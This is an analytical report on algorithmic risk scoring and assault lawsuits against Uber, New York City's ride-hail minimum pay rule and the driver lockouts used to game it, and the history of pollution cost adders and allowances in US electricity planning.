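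Uber keeps a "holdout group" of trips on which it takes no action based on the S-RAD score, according to *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If Uber assigns trips to this group at random, comparing them with other trips would measure S-RAD's effect.

Uber would need far more trips to measure S-RAD's effect on serious reports than on all reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in all reports at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 23 million trips with S-RAD and 23 million without it, or roughly two weeks of US trips at its average volume in those years. For serious reports alone, it would need about 750 million trips in each group, or 17 months of all its US trips. Uber could therefore have a reliable estimate of a 10% reduction in all reports and still be very uncertain about S-RAD's effect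 on the worst assaults.

### Reports per trip

Between 2017 and 2022, Uber received reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 US trips. Uber puts its total US trips in those years at 6.3 billion, so about one trip in 15,700 led to a report.

Uber had earlier published only 12,522 reports for the period, or about one per 503,000 trips. All were from the five most serious of the 21 categories it tracks, and those five include forced kissing and rape. Uber also cites a rate of one per 5 million trips for "the most serious" reports, but that would be only about 1,260 reports, so the rate must refer to a much narrower group.

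Neither total measures the true number of incidents. Nilles says that about 75% of the 400,181 reports were less serious, that Uber hasn't audited most of them, and that some are false reports from people seeking refunds. But Uber employees have acknowledged that victims probably underreport assaults out of fear or shame, or because the driver knows where they live.

### Blocking the riskiest tenth

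In a deposition shown at a 2026 trial, a lawyer for Jaylynn Dean, a passenger who said her driver had raped her, suggested that Uber could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores. The cost of such a rule, counted in trips, is

trips blocked per report prevented = (10% × all trips) / (50% × all reports)

Across all 400,181 reports, Uber would have blocked 630 million trips and prevented about 200,000 reports, or one for every 3,150 trips blocked. The table repeats the calculation for more serious reports. The middle row covers the quarter of reports outside Nilles's "less serious" group.

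| Reports counted | Number, 2017–2022 | Trips per report | Trips blocked per report prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assault and misconduct | 400,181 | 15,700 | 3,150 |
| Excluding "less serious" reports | about 100,000 | 63,000 | 12,600 |
| Five most serious categories | 12,522 | 503,000 | 100,600 |

These figures depend on the lawyer's suggestion being correct for misconduct and the most serious assaults as well as for reported assaults in general. It also has to apply to all six years, although Uber didn't use S-RAD nationwide until 2022. The calculation also treats every blocked trip as one that never takes place.

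On the same assumptions, both sides have a point. A trip in the riskiest tenth would be nine times as likely to lead to a report as a trip outside it, so the score would be useful. But 99.97% of the trips in that tenth would end without a report, which fits Uber's statement that it can't predict individual incidents. At that rate, a score of 0.81, for example, can't mean an 81% chance of assault. Wong testified that the score is not a probability and that Uber uses it only to compare pairings and assess risk in real time.

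### Rematching and stranded riders

Uber's main objection to blocking is that it would leave people without a ride, and they might then drive drunk or walk home unsafely. Its example is a rule that refuses all late-night requests from bars. Such a rule would strand many people, but S-RAD scores each pairing of rider and driver, so a rider whose first match is blocked may still get another driver.

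Suppose Uber finds another driver for 90% of the blocked trips, and the new pairings are as safe as those in the lower-scoring 90%. Uber would then lose 63 million trips instead of 630 million and prevent about 180,000 reports. That is one report prevented for every 350 trips lost, a ninth as many lost trips per report as without the new pairings.

The rule prevents fewer reports if most of the risk comes from the hour, the place or the rider's condition. If changing the driver reduces the risk by only a fifth, the rule prevents about 56,000 reports, or one for every 1,120 trips lost. Choosing between these estimates would require knowing how much scores vary among the drivers available for the same request.

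The calculation also omits what happens to riders who lose a trip. Some would take a taxi or use Lyft, which has its own sexual assault cases, and others might drive after drinking. If one in 1,000 lost trips led to a serious crash and no blocked rider got another driver, the rule would cause about 100 crashes for each serious report it prevented. If Uber safely rematched 90% of blocked riders, the rule would cause about 11. Uber's objection is therefore much stronger against blocking that leaves riders without a car than against blocking that makes them wait.

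Underreporting inflates the estimate of how many trips Uber would have to block per incident. If victims reported only one incident in three and the score predicted unreported incidents equally well, the number would be about 1,050 instead of 3,150. Blocking trips would reduce the earnings of drivers who work mostly at night, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

Uber could also warn riders and let them decide. Wong said giving riders their risk scores would not be practical. Uber also left information about risky days and times out of its public safety reports. According to one internal presentation, publishing it could reduce the number of users at peak times. Nilles said Uber didn't want to push people toward more dangerous ways of getting home. Riders who don't know when the risk is highest can't respond by travelling at another time or with another company, so Uber faces little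 pressure from lost business to reduce the risk.

### Matching women with women

According to Steel, Uber tested assigning female drivers to female passengers and found that this made trips much safer for both. In 2019 it introduced an option in Saudi Arabia that let women drivers choose women passengers, but it held back a similar option in the United States for years.

The reasons staff gave in internal messages were worries about culture wars, political backlash and sex discrimination lawsuits, which Uber estimated could cost more than $100 million. Executives reviewed the decision several times while reports of serious assaults rose between 2023 and 2024. In the fall of 2024 they approved a US pilot to start that November, then postponed it days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. According to an internal document, it was "not the right environment to launch".

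On July 23, 2025, Uber announced that it would test the option in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit. Nilles said the company had needed time to consider cultural and legal questions and to build a reliable service.

Requests for a woman driver are harder to fill reliably where few drivers are women. Suppose a fifth of the drivers in an area are women and drivers are scattered at random. The average distance to the nearest driver is proportional to one over the square root of the number of drivers per square mile, so the nearest woman would be about 2.2 times as far away as the nearest driver of either sex, and a four-minute wait would become about nine minutes. An optional feature lets each rider decide whether the longer wait is worth it. More women might also become drivers if they could choose their passengers, since Uber's research found that safety was among the main reasons women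 gave for not driving.

### *Dean v. Uber*

In July 2025 Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who oversees the federal lawsuits against Uber, ruled that the plaintiffs could challenge Uber's failure to block risky pairings as negligence but not as a product defect (*Pretrial Order No. 28*, 2025). He compared the matching algorithm to a dispatcher who sends out drivers, so the failure was a possible fault in Uber's service. The lack of an option to request a driver of the same gender could count as a product defect, because such an option would be a feature of the app that riders control.

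*Dean v. Uber*, the first federal case to reach trial, tested both kinds of claim in Phoenix. Dean was 19 and had been drinking when she ordered a ride to her hotel in November 2023. S-RAD scored the pairing 0.81, above the late-night average for the Phoenix area, and Uber didn't warn her. The score alone doesn't show whether the trip exceeded Uber's threshold for blocking. Uber maintained that the sex between Dean and the driver was consensual, but the driver acknowledged in a deposition that Dean could not consent. Uber's lawyers said the driver had no criminal history and had top ratings from passengers.

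In February 2026 the jury ordered Uber to pay Dean $8.5 million. It found that the driver was Uber's apparent agent. Under the doctrine of apparent agency, a company can be liable for someone, even a contractor, who appears to customers to be acting on its behalf. The jury rejected the claim that Uber had been negligent in its safety practices. It also rejected the claim that the app was defective because it didn't require dashboard cameras or let women request female drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026).

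The $8.5 million compensated Dean for harm to her mental health. Her lawyers had asked for $144 million in total, and the jury awarded no punitive damages, according to The Star's *Uber found liable in rape by driver* (2026). Uber said the verdict showed it had acted responsibly. It said it would appeal the finding on agency, arguing that the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions.

### Other verdicts and settlements

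In September 2025, a California state jury found that Uber had been negligent in its safety practices, but that this negligence was not a substantial cause of the assault, so Uber owed nothing. The trip took place in 2016, before S-RAD existed.

The second federal trial, in North Carolina in April 2026, concerned a driver who grabbed a passenger's inner thigh in 2019. The jury awarded her $5,000. Breyer had already ruled that Uber was a common carrier under North Carolina law and couldn't pass its duty to transport passengers safely on to its drivers, according to Law360's *Uber's Latest Bellwether Loss Could Portend Trouble For Co* (2026). Uber itself had picked this case for trial, according to The New York Times' *Second Jury Finds Uber Responsible for Sexual Assault by a Driver* (2026). The company said it would appeal.

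According to Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL* (2026), there were nearly 4,000 lawsuits by July, and Breyer asked for new test cases because the verdicts had given no clear guidance on negligence. A third federal trial was due to begin in Texas on September 30, but Uber settled with the passenger just before opening statements, as Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reported. In 2025, Uber had also settled more than 100 suits brought by a single law firm.

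Neither federal award depended on how Uber had set S-RAD. A company liable for its drivers' assaults has to pay even if its thresholds were reasonable, so the awards work like a penalty on each assault that reaches court. That could give Uber a reason to tighten the thresholds, but only if it can predict the penalty.

Castillo's Houston data imply gross revenue of about $12 a trip. At that rate, blocking 100,600 trips to prevent one serious report would cost about $1.2 million in fares, part of which would have gone to drivers. Blocking would save Uber money if it expected to pay $8.5 million for every serious report, but not if it expected to pay $5,000 or if few victims sued.

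### The drivers Uber didn't send

Future trials may reveal more about the thresholds. In May 2026 Breyer ordered Uber to disclose S-RAD data in all new cases and in 200 existing ones that the plaintiffs select. Uber must give the trip's score, say whether the trip was in the holdout group, and provide a sheet showing the score's components and the day and night thresholds, or explain why no sheet is available. It must also list the other pairings it scored for the same request and give, for each, the driver's gender or inferred gender, the score, and the waiting time or distance.

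With that list, a jury could see whether a safer match was available and how much longer the passenger would have waited for it. If a driver with a score of 0.4 was two minutes farther away than one with 0.81, Uber would have to explain why saving two minutes mattered more than reducing the risk. If every available driver scored about 0.8, Uber could have avoided the risk only by blocking the trip.

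The disclosures cover only trips that led to lawsuits, so they can't show how often equally risky trips ended safely. They also depend on Uber having kept the data. At a hearing in April, the court asked Uber about its preservation of S-RAD data. *Stipulation re Extension of Time to File Response re S-RAD Preservation* (Uber and Plaintiffs' Co-Lead Counsel, 2026) gave the company until May 15 to answer.

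## Minimum pay rules for ride-hailing drivers

A ride-hailing company that pays drivers only for trips can shorten passengers' waits by keeping many idle drivers on the road without paying for their idle time. In 2018, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) tried to make companies pay for that time by adopting a minimum payment for each trip that was meant to rise when drivers spent more of their time without passengers.

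Parrott and Reich (2018) analysed the plan for the TLC in *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers*. They found that 85% of app drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour after expenses, the rate they treated as the self-employed equivalent of a $15 wage with some paid time off. Simply raising pay per trip could backfire, because part-time drivers would log in for longer and all drivers would get fewer trips per hour.

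### Paying for empty time

The utilization rate is the time drivers spend carrying passengers divided by all the time they are logged in, including waiting and driving to pickups. The rule divides a trip's pay by this rate:

minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / utilization rate

The mileage rate covers the cost of the car, and the per-minute rate pays for the driver's time. If drivers are logged in for ten hours and carry passengers for five, the utilization rate is 50%. The formula then doubles the pay for those five hours, so drivers earn the basic rate for all ten.

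Since March 2026 the minimum has been $1.283 per mile and $0.681 per minute, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026). These figures already include the division by utilization. The basic rates are about $0.879 per mile and $0.363 per minute. A 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip comes to $17.48 at the basic rates. Dividing by a utilization rate of 58% gives $30.14, while a rate of 50% gives $34.96. The extra $4.82 acts as a penalty on the company for idle drivers.

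Parrott and Reich expected companies to respond by signing up fewer drivers, lining up each driver's next trip earlier and offering more shared rides. They forecast that fares would rise by 5% or less and waits by 12 to 15 seconds. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (2020), from the Center for New York City Affairs, where Parrott worked, compared June 2018 with June 2019, a few months after the rule took effect. Gross hourly pay rose 8.8% to $30.75, utilization increased, and waits fell by about a minute. Fares rose 5.9%, but they also rose in Chicago, so the rule may not have been the cause.

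### Raising the rate by locking drivers out

Suppose the city's drivers log 100,000 hours in total and carry passengers for 50,000 of them. To raise utilization from 50% to 53%, the companies could either fill another 3,000 hours with passenger trips or block drivers from logging in for 5,660 of the idle hours. The blocked drivers may still be sitting in their cars, but that time no longer counts toward the total hours.

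Lockouts reduce pay because the formula doesn't count the hours when drivers are locked out. If drivers in the ten-hour example lose one idle hour to a lockout, utilization rises from 50% to 55.6%. Once the formula uses the new rate, drivers earn nine hours of basic pay instead of ten for the same five hours of trips.

Lyft began restricting drivers' access to its app in June 2019, according to Vice's *The Lockout*. Most drivers had to complete 100 rides in 30 days to log in whenever they liked. Lyft raised the quota to 180 that October, when its average vehicle made 113 trips. Uber introduced access tiers in September. By March 2020 an ordinary Uber driver needed 425 trips a month for unrestricted access, about twice the recent average per vehicle.

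Some drivers slept in their cars so that they could log in whenever the app let them. One said their weekly earnings, after vehicle costs, had dropped from $1,500 to $500. The restrictions lasted until the pandemic began in the spring of 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024).

### The 53% threshold

Parrott and Reich evaluated a design with a separate utilization rate for each company, updated every quarter. By 2024 the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) was using one rate for the whole industry and updating it once a year. According to the TLC's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the formula used 58% if utilization in the previous calendar year was at least 53%. Otherwise, it used the actual utilization rate from March.

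A drop in utilization from 53% to 52.9% would therefore have raised the minimum for the example trip from $30.14 to $33.04, an increase of 9.6%. Uber and Lyft provided about 22 million trips in December 2025, and at that volume each extra dollar per trip would cost them about $265 million a year. But if utilization was safely above 53%, a little more idle time cost them nothing.

AutoMarketplace (2023) reported in *NYC Uber & Lyft Utilization Rates Rapidly Declining* that the TLC had first proposed a 56% threshold but lowered it in March 2023. From May 2023 to April 2024, utilization was 53.3%, barely above the new threshold. Because the formula still used 58%, the minimum covered only about 92% of drivers' logged-in time. Uber started locking drivers out in May 2024, and Lyft soon followed.

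### The 2024 lockouts

One full-time driver told Bloomberg that earnings for a ten-hour day had fallen from $300 to $350 to barely $170. Uber and Lyft said they locked drivers out of their apps when demand was low. For *How Uber and Lyft Used a Loophole to Deny NYC Drivers Millions* (2024), Lung, Yin and colleagues collected data from more than 800 drivers and found lockouts at almost every hour of every day, including in busy areas. They estimated that the lockouts could save the companies tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies called the estimate too simple because it ignored the riders they would lose if they raised fares to cover higher pay.

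The reporters gathered their data through a WhatsApp tool, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. The sample included about 1% of the city's drivers, and those who had been locked out were probably more likely to respond. It is therefore better evidence that lockouts happened at all hours than of how much the average driver lost. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which campaigned against lockouts, put the loss at $5,000 to $8,000 per driver a year, according to Brooklyn Eagle (2024).

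Uber and Lyft both acknowledged that lockouts hurt drivers but blamed the pay rule. Uber objected that it had to pay more when Lyft's drivers were idle. For example, if Uber's drivers account for three-quarters of logged-in hours and are busy 55% of the time, while Lyft's are busy 47% of the time, the citywide rate is 53%. If Lyft's rate then falls to 43%, the citywide rate falls to 52% and both companies owe more per trip.

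Uber had a point about the shared average, but the rule didn't require lockouts, although Uber wrote in its app that "TLC rules force us to limit access". The companies could have accepted the higher payments or signed up fewer drivers in earlier years, though Uber had frozen sign-ups in April 2023 and Lyft said it had stopped that year too.

Drivers locked out by Uber also switched to Lyft, which then had more idle drivers and locked some out too, according to NY1's *Uber, Lyft drivers still locked out of apps after city-brokered agreement* (2024). In July 2024 the city dropped its threat of new pay rules after both companies agreed to cut back on lockouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024). The deal depended on Lyft raising its utilization to at least 50%. Bhairavi Desai, head of the Taxi Workers Alliance, pointed out that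 Lyft could do that by locking out more drivers. Uber stopped its lockouts in September, but Lyft was still locking drivers out in October, according to Robinson (2024).

The companies seem to have avoided the higher payments. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC)'s *Driver Pay Rates* gives a minimum of $0.605 per minute from March 2025 and $0.659 from August, when a new formula took effect. Multiplying the March figure by 58% and the August figure by the new utilization rate of 53.3% gives the same basic rate, about $0.351. So the TLC was still using 58% that spring, which under the old rule meant that utilization was at least 53% in 2024.

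Reich called the lockouts an effort to "game the formula", according to West Hawaii Today (2024). When Lung and colleagues asked Uber about Reich's criticism, a spokesperson said the company was raising utilization "just as his paper called for". That was literally true, but Uber and Lyft controlled who could log in, so they could improve the citywide average by changing who was counted. New York's surge cap had a related weakness because it depended on Uber's past prices.

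### The 2025 changes

In June 2025 the TLC replaced the automatic adjustment with fixed utilization rates of 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance, taken from the last 12 months before the lockouts. A company must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day, and must keep the app open to a driver for 16 hours after login. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

The rule makes exceptions for misconduct and for drivers who cancel or decline too many trips. One public comment in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay High Volume For-Hire Vehicles* warned that companies could set performance standards that drivers can't meet and use them to justify restricting access.

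The TLC described the change as a pay rise of about 5% over 2024 rates. It had proposed 6.1% but reduced the figure after objections from Uber and Lyft, according to TTNews' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. The minimum for the 7.5-mile trip rose only 1.1% from its level just before August, from $28.76 to $29.08. The rate per mile fell by 12%, so trips averaging more than about 19 miles per hour paid less than before. The minimum for a 40-minute, 20-mile trip, for example, fell from $52.48 to $51.18.

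Fixed rates remove the companies' incentive to lock drivers out of their apps, but also the penalty companies faced for leaving drivers idle. If utilization fell to 45%, the time part of the minimum would be $18.39 per logged-in hour instead of the intended $21.78. The TLC says it will monitor utilization and can change the fixed rates by amending the rule, which is slower than the old annual update. Its cap on vehicle licences still limits how many cars can work.

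*Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reports that by December 2025, Uber was admitting new drivers from a waitlist of about 10,000. Ride-hailing trips had grown 6.4% in a year, so there may have been work for them. But if the new drivers increased idle time for all drivers, Uber would no longer have to pay more per trip to make up for it.

When the rule changed, Uber said it didn't expect further lockouts. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) describes lockouts as a past practice. It puts drivers' median weekly earnings before expenses at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026, consistent with levels since 2021. Without figures for hours worked, these earnings don't show whether hourly pay recovered. The average wait rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 minutes a year later, still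 within the range since 2018.

A company can also remove a driver permanently. The city passed a law to bar Uber and Lyft from doing so without formal notice or an investigation. Both sued, arguing that the law would force them to keep bad drivers who threaten safety (Reuters, *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*, 2026). The assault cases behind S-RAD make that a serious concern. A federal court blocked the law, and unions have asked an appeals court to revive it (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*).

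### Other ways to pay for waiting

A pay floor for each logged-in hour would be simpler for drivers to check, but on its own it would give the company a stronger reason to lock drivers out, because lockouts would save money immediately instead of the following year. Suppose a company has $50 to spend on drivers for each hour of passenger travel and owes every logged-in driver $30 an hour. In a quiet hour with 30 hours of passenger travel, it can afford 50 drivers. If 100 want to work, it has a reason to turn half of them away and little reason to admit new ones. Riders would wait longer if there were fewer spare cars, or pay higher fares if the company kept more drivers on. The city would also need rules for drivers who log in but decline trips, or who use two apps at once.

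Requiring notice of a lockout lets drivers plan their week, but it doesn't replace the lost income. The company then has to predict demand three days ahead. If it admits too many drivers, it may raise fares to cover the cost of keeping them. Riders wait longer if it admits too few. It may also keep its waitlist closed, because it can't lock out surplus drivers at short notice.

Separate utilization rates for Uber and Lyft would stop each company from paying for the other's idle drivers. However, each would then keep the whole benefit of its own lockouts. A smaller company may also find it harder to keep drivers busy, so separate rates could raise Lyft's costs and reduce competition.

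The TLC could instead count locked-out hours as logged-in time. It now requires companies to report when they prevent a driver from becoming available and whether the reason was "supply management", so it should have the data. Locking drivers out would then no longer raise the utilization rate, and a formula that used the actual rate could again penalize companies for idle drivers. Would-be drivers would be hurt most, because companies would have a strong reason to restrict sign-ups. Riders might also wait longer because companies would keep fewer spare cars on the road.

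Companies can also recover the cost of a pay floor in ways the floor doesn't regulate. After New York's minimum pay standard for app delivery workers took effect in December 2023, Uber and DoorDash moved the tip prompt to less prominent places in their apps. The city says this cost workers more than $550 million in tips, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026).

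### Uber's share of fares in Britain

New York knows what drivers earn because it requires the companies to report it. In Britain, drivers used their legal right to obtain their own data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), produced with the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. It examines what changed after March 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which uses software to set the fare and the driver's pay for each trip.

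Drivers' average hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation, and they spent 23 more minutes a day waiting for trips. Uber's share of fares rose from a fixed 25% to an average of 29%. It took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, and on some trips it kept more than half. Fares per driver hour rose from £32.82 to £43.50, but these figures must measure hours or inflation differently from the pay figures, because a 29% cut of £43.50 would leave the driver about £31 an hour, not £19.

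Uber rejected the study and called its share of fares stable, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate if Uber's figure covers all its British drivers. The study's 258 drivers volunteered their data, and those whose pay had fallen may have been keener to take part. The study also compares pay before and after the change, so a rise in the number of drivers could explain some of the extra waiting. Uber could help settle this by publishing how its share varies across all its trips.

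New York's rule would limit only part of what the study describes, because it bases a driver's minimum pay on time and distance, regardless of the fare. The current minimum for the 7.5-mile trip is $30.05, so Uber can keep up to 25% of a $40 fare and up to 50% of a $60 fare.

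## Pollution and affordability in electricity planning and rates

Around 1990, several US states tried to make electricity utilities account for pollution without charging them for it. Regulators told each utility to add a sum, called an externality adder, to a power source's cost for every ton of pollution it would emit, then pick the source with the lowest total. Unlike New York City's pay formula, which cost ride-hailing companies money when drivers sat idle, the adder affected only the comparison between sources. Nobody paid it when the utility chose a plant or when the plant ran.

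### How an adder changes a comparison

Massachusetts set its adders in 1990. *Electricity Generation and Environmental Externalities* (Kanhouwa and McNerney, 1995), a federal study of three states, lists them in 1989 dollars: $6,500 per ton of nitrogen oxides, $1,500 per ton of sulphur oxides and $22 per ton of carbon dioxide.

Suppose a Massachusetts utility needs new supply and can choose coal, gas or wind. For each megawatt-hour (MWh), the coal plant emits 1 ton of carbon dioxide, 0.003 tons of sulphur oxides and 0.002 tons of nitrogen oxides. The gas plant emits 0.45 tons of carbon dioxide and 0.0002 tons of nitrogen oxides.

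| Source | Direct cost per MWh | Adder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $45.00 | $39.50 | $84.50 |
| Gas | $50.00 | $11.20 | $61.20 |
| Wind | $75.00 | $0 | $75.00 |

Without the adder, the utility would choose coal. With it, the utility chooses gas, with wind ranked second, and pays $50 per MWh rather than $61.20.

New York's adder for a new coal plant was about $14 per MWh. That would bring the coal plant in the example to $59, well below the wind farm. The two states disagreed most about carbon dioxide, which Massachusetts valued at $24 a ton in 1992 dollars and New York at $1, although a ton does the same damage to the climate wherever a plant emits it.

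The Massachusetts regulator agreed that an adder should ideally equal the damage a ton of pollution does, but it found the available damage estimates unreliable. It used the cost of pollution controls instead, reasoning that the controls society requires show what society will pay to avoid the pollution. It based the sulphur figure on the cost of scrubbers and the carbon figure on the cost of planting trees.

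California's energy commission calculated both kinds of value, and they could rank pollutants differently. In the Los Angeles area, it put the damage from a ton of small particles at $47,620 and the cost of controlling it at $5,700. For a ton of nitrogen oxides, the damage was $14,483 and the control cost was $26,400. A planner using control costs would therefore treat a ton of nitrogen oxides as nearly five times as bad as a ton of particles, but one using damage would treat it as less than a third as bad.

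### What utilities chose

GAO's *Electricity Supply* (1995) reported that considering environmental costs had generally not affected whether utilities chose renewable power, because renewable power cost so much more than power from fossil fuels. Sixteen states quantified environmental costs, and nine others considered them without quantifying them. Utilities that did buy renewable power did so mainly because special programs required it.

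Kanhouwa and McNerney reached the same conclusion about Massachusetts, Wisconsin and California. The inflation-adjusted price of natural gas fell by almost half between 1983 and 1993, so gas was usually the cheapest choice with or without an adder. Utilities also needed few new plants. The largest utility in Massachusetts and the largest in California both expected to have enough capacity until 2002.

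The California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) drew up one plan with adders and one without. The plan without them included 17 simple gas turbines and 16 combined-cycle units by 2012. Combined-cycle units produce more electricity from the same gas. The plan with adders included 11 turbines and 19 combined-cycle units. PG&E didn't include renewable plants or programs to reduce demand among the options, so the software couldn't have chosen them, however high the adders were.

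New England Electric, the largest utility in Massachusetts, bought renewable power through a separate voluntary program. It received 41 bids and selected seven projects, which it expected in 1993 to cost $27 million more than the power they would replace. When it added a carbon adder of $10 a ton to the calculation, the extra cost became a saving of $19.5 million, and at $24 the saving grew to $83.7 million. Most of the change came from four landfill projects that would burn methane, a strong greenhouse gas, instead of letting it escape. The wind farm still cost $7.1 million more than ordinary power at $24 a ton. On these figures, it would have needed an adder of roughly $42 to break even.

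Adders could also protect old plants. Suppose a utility can keep running an old coal plant for $52 per MWh or build the $50 gas plant. If the adder applies only to new plants, the gas plant's total rises to $61.20 and the utility keeps burning coal. In a study for state regulators, Rose, Centolella and Hobbs (1994) concluded that programs affecting only new sources, such as adders, were less effective and more costly than pollution taxes or tradable allowances. Taxes and allowances also give existing plants a reason to cut emissions.

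### The Massachusetts ruling

The National Coal Association and Massachusetts Electric, a subsidiary of New England Electric, challenged the adders in court. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled in their favor in December 1994, in *Massachusetts Electric Company vs. Department of Public Utilities*, but did not go as far as the coal association wanted.

The court rejected the association's argument that the utility regulator had no authority to consider the environment. The regulator could tell a utility to avoid a power source if reasonably foreseeable new restrictions or pollution taxes would make it expensive, because customers would eventually pay those costs. But it could not raise customers' rates solely to spare other people illness, damaged crops or a lower quality of life. Only the legislature could give it that power, as legislatures in several other states had done.

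In effect, the ruling let the regulator count an externality only to the extent that the utility could expect to pay for it. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage and there is a 30% chance of a future tax of $20 a ton. The regulator could count the expected tax of $6, but not the remaining $44 of damage.

Wisconsin had already taken this narrower approach. Its commission told utilities to count $15 for each ton of carbon dioxide because it expected future rules on greenhouse gases, and it set no values for other air pollutants because its authority over them was in dispute. In June 1995, Massachusetts replaced its planning rules with new ones that left out the adders.

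By then the planning process was disappearing. In February 1995, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) overturned the auction that California utilities were going to use to buy new power, partly because only certain kinds of generator could bid. California cancelled the auction that July. Several states were also preparing to let independent generators compete to sell power. An independent company builds a plant if it expects revenue to exceed its own costs, so it has no reason to include a cost that regulators add only when comparing options.

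### Sulphur dioxide allowances

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 instead capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and required a plant's owner to hold one allowance for each ton the plant emitted. Owners could trade allowances, as in the kind of scheme that Weitzman credited to Dales.

Allowances have a market price, so using them adds to the cost of running a plant. Suppose that for each MWh, a plant burning high-sulphur coal costs $20 to run and emits 0.015 tons of sulphur dioxide, while a plant burning low-sulphur coal costs $21.50 and emits 0.005 tons. With allowances at $100 per ton, the plants cost $21.50 and $22 per MWh including allowances, so the high-sulphur plant runs first. At $200, they cost $23 and $22.50, and the order reverses. The same is true even if the government gave the owner its allowances for free, because the owner could sell any it didn't use.

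Allowances therefore affected old and new plants every hour, whoever owned them, while adders affected only a utility's occasional decisions about new supply. Competition between generators didn't weaken the allowance scheme, because every competitor needed allowances.

The two policies worked poorly together. If an adder led a Massachusetts utility to emit one ton less, the utility could sell the spare allowance and another plant could emit that ton. Massachusetts therefore told utilities not to apply the sulphur adder to emissions covered by allowances. But one utility pointed out that the national price of an allowance doesn't necessarily match the harm a ton does in New England. A plant upwind of Boston pays the same for a ton as one in a remote area.

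Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to less than 1 million in 2020. Stricter rules and the shift from coal to gas caused much of the later decline. They also left so many allowances unused that the allowance price fell almost to zero and the original cap was no longer a binding constraint.

### Carbon costs up to 2026

Some states now cap carbon dioxide in a similar way. Generators need allowances in California and in the eastern states of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which include New York and Massachusetts. At $20 a ton, allowances add $8 per MWh to the running cost of a gas plant that emits 0.4 tons per MWh. State legislatures can tighten or abandon these limits. In 2025, California extended its program to 2045, while Pennsylvania repealed a rule that would have brought it into the eastern group.

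Massachusetts also limits its power plants' emissions directly, through its environmental regulator, MassDEP, rather than its utility regulator. MassDEP's *Analysis of 310 CMR 7.74 and 7.75* (2017) projected that this limit and a clean energy requirement would reduce emissions in the state and across New England.

Once the state had such rules, utilities could count the cost of complying with them. Synapse Energy Economics (2018) estimated what Massachusetts customers save when an efficiency program avoids a kilowatt-hour of summer peak use. They save 11.69 cents before counting the cost of complying with the state's climate law, which adds 2.09 cents, or 18%. The regional estimate included another 4.36 cents for carbon costs not reflected in power prices, but Massachusetts didn't use that amount. The court had drawn much the same line in 1994, counting likely compliance costs but not other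 damage.

The federal government has never set a national price on carbon dioxide from power plants. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a metric ton does about $190 of damage. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the federal group that had produced such estimates, and that June the EPA proposed repealing its carbon limits for power plants. In February 2026, it rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its carbon limits on vehicles.

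These changes matter most where planners count only the costs a utility expects to pay. If a utility thinks there is a 50% chance of a $40 carbon price during a plant's life, it should add $20 a ton to the comparison. If federal policy leads it to lower that estimate to 20%, the added cost drops to $8, even though a ton still does as much damage. A value based on damage avoids this problem. Colorado and Washington passed laws in 2019 requiring utilities to include such a value in planning, which gave their regulators the kind of authority that the Massachusetts court had found missing.

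### When the software may overload a line

Grid operators also have to respect limits on how much power each transmission line can carry. The software that dispatches power plants treats many of these limits as soft constraints, with a set penalty for exceeding them.

Suppose a remote plant can produce power for $30 per MWh, a city plant can produce it for $150, and the line between their regions is over its limit. Moving 1 MWh of generation from the remote plant to the city plant costs an extra $120. Because power spreads over many lines, this move might reduce the flow on the overloaded line by only 0.05 MWh. Relieving the line by 1 MWh would then cost $120 / 0.05, or $2,400, which is the shadow price of the limit. If the penalty is $2,000 per MWh over the limit, the software leaves the line overloaded.

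PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has used a standard penalty of $2,000 per MWh in its real-time market since 2019. PJM proposes the market rules, and FERC has to approve them.

A schedule that slightly exceeds the limit doesn't usually damage the line at once, because operators set many limits low enough to allow for the sudden failure of another line. Operators can also order particular plants to run, so a person still decides what to do about a serious overload, which the software would treat as just another cost.

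Unlike an adder, this penalty can affect what customers pay. In the example, the price in the city would be $130, which is the remote plant's $30 plus 0.05 × $2,000. A higher penalty would raise that price and give companies more reason to build plants or lines there. But a higher penalty, like the $9,000 price cap in Texas, would do little good during an emergency when nobody could supply more power.

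### Who should pay for the grid?

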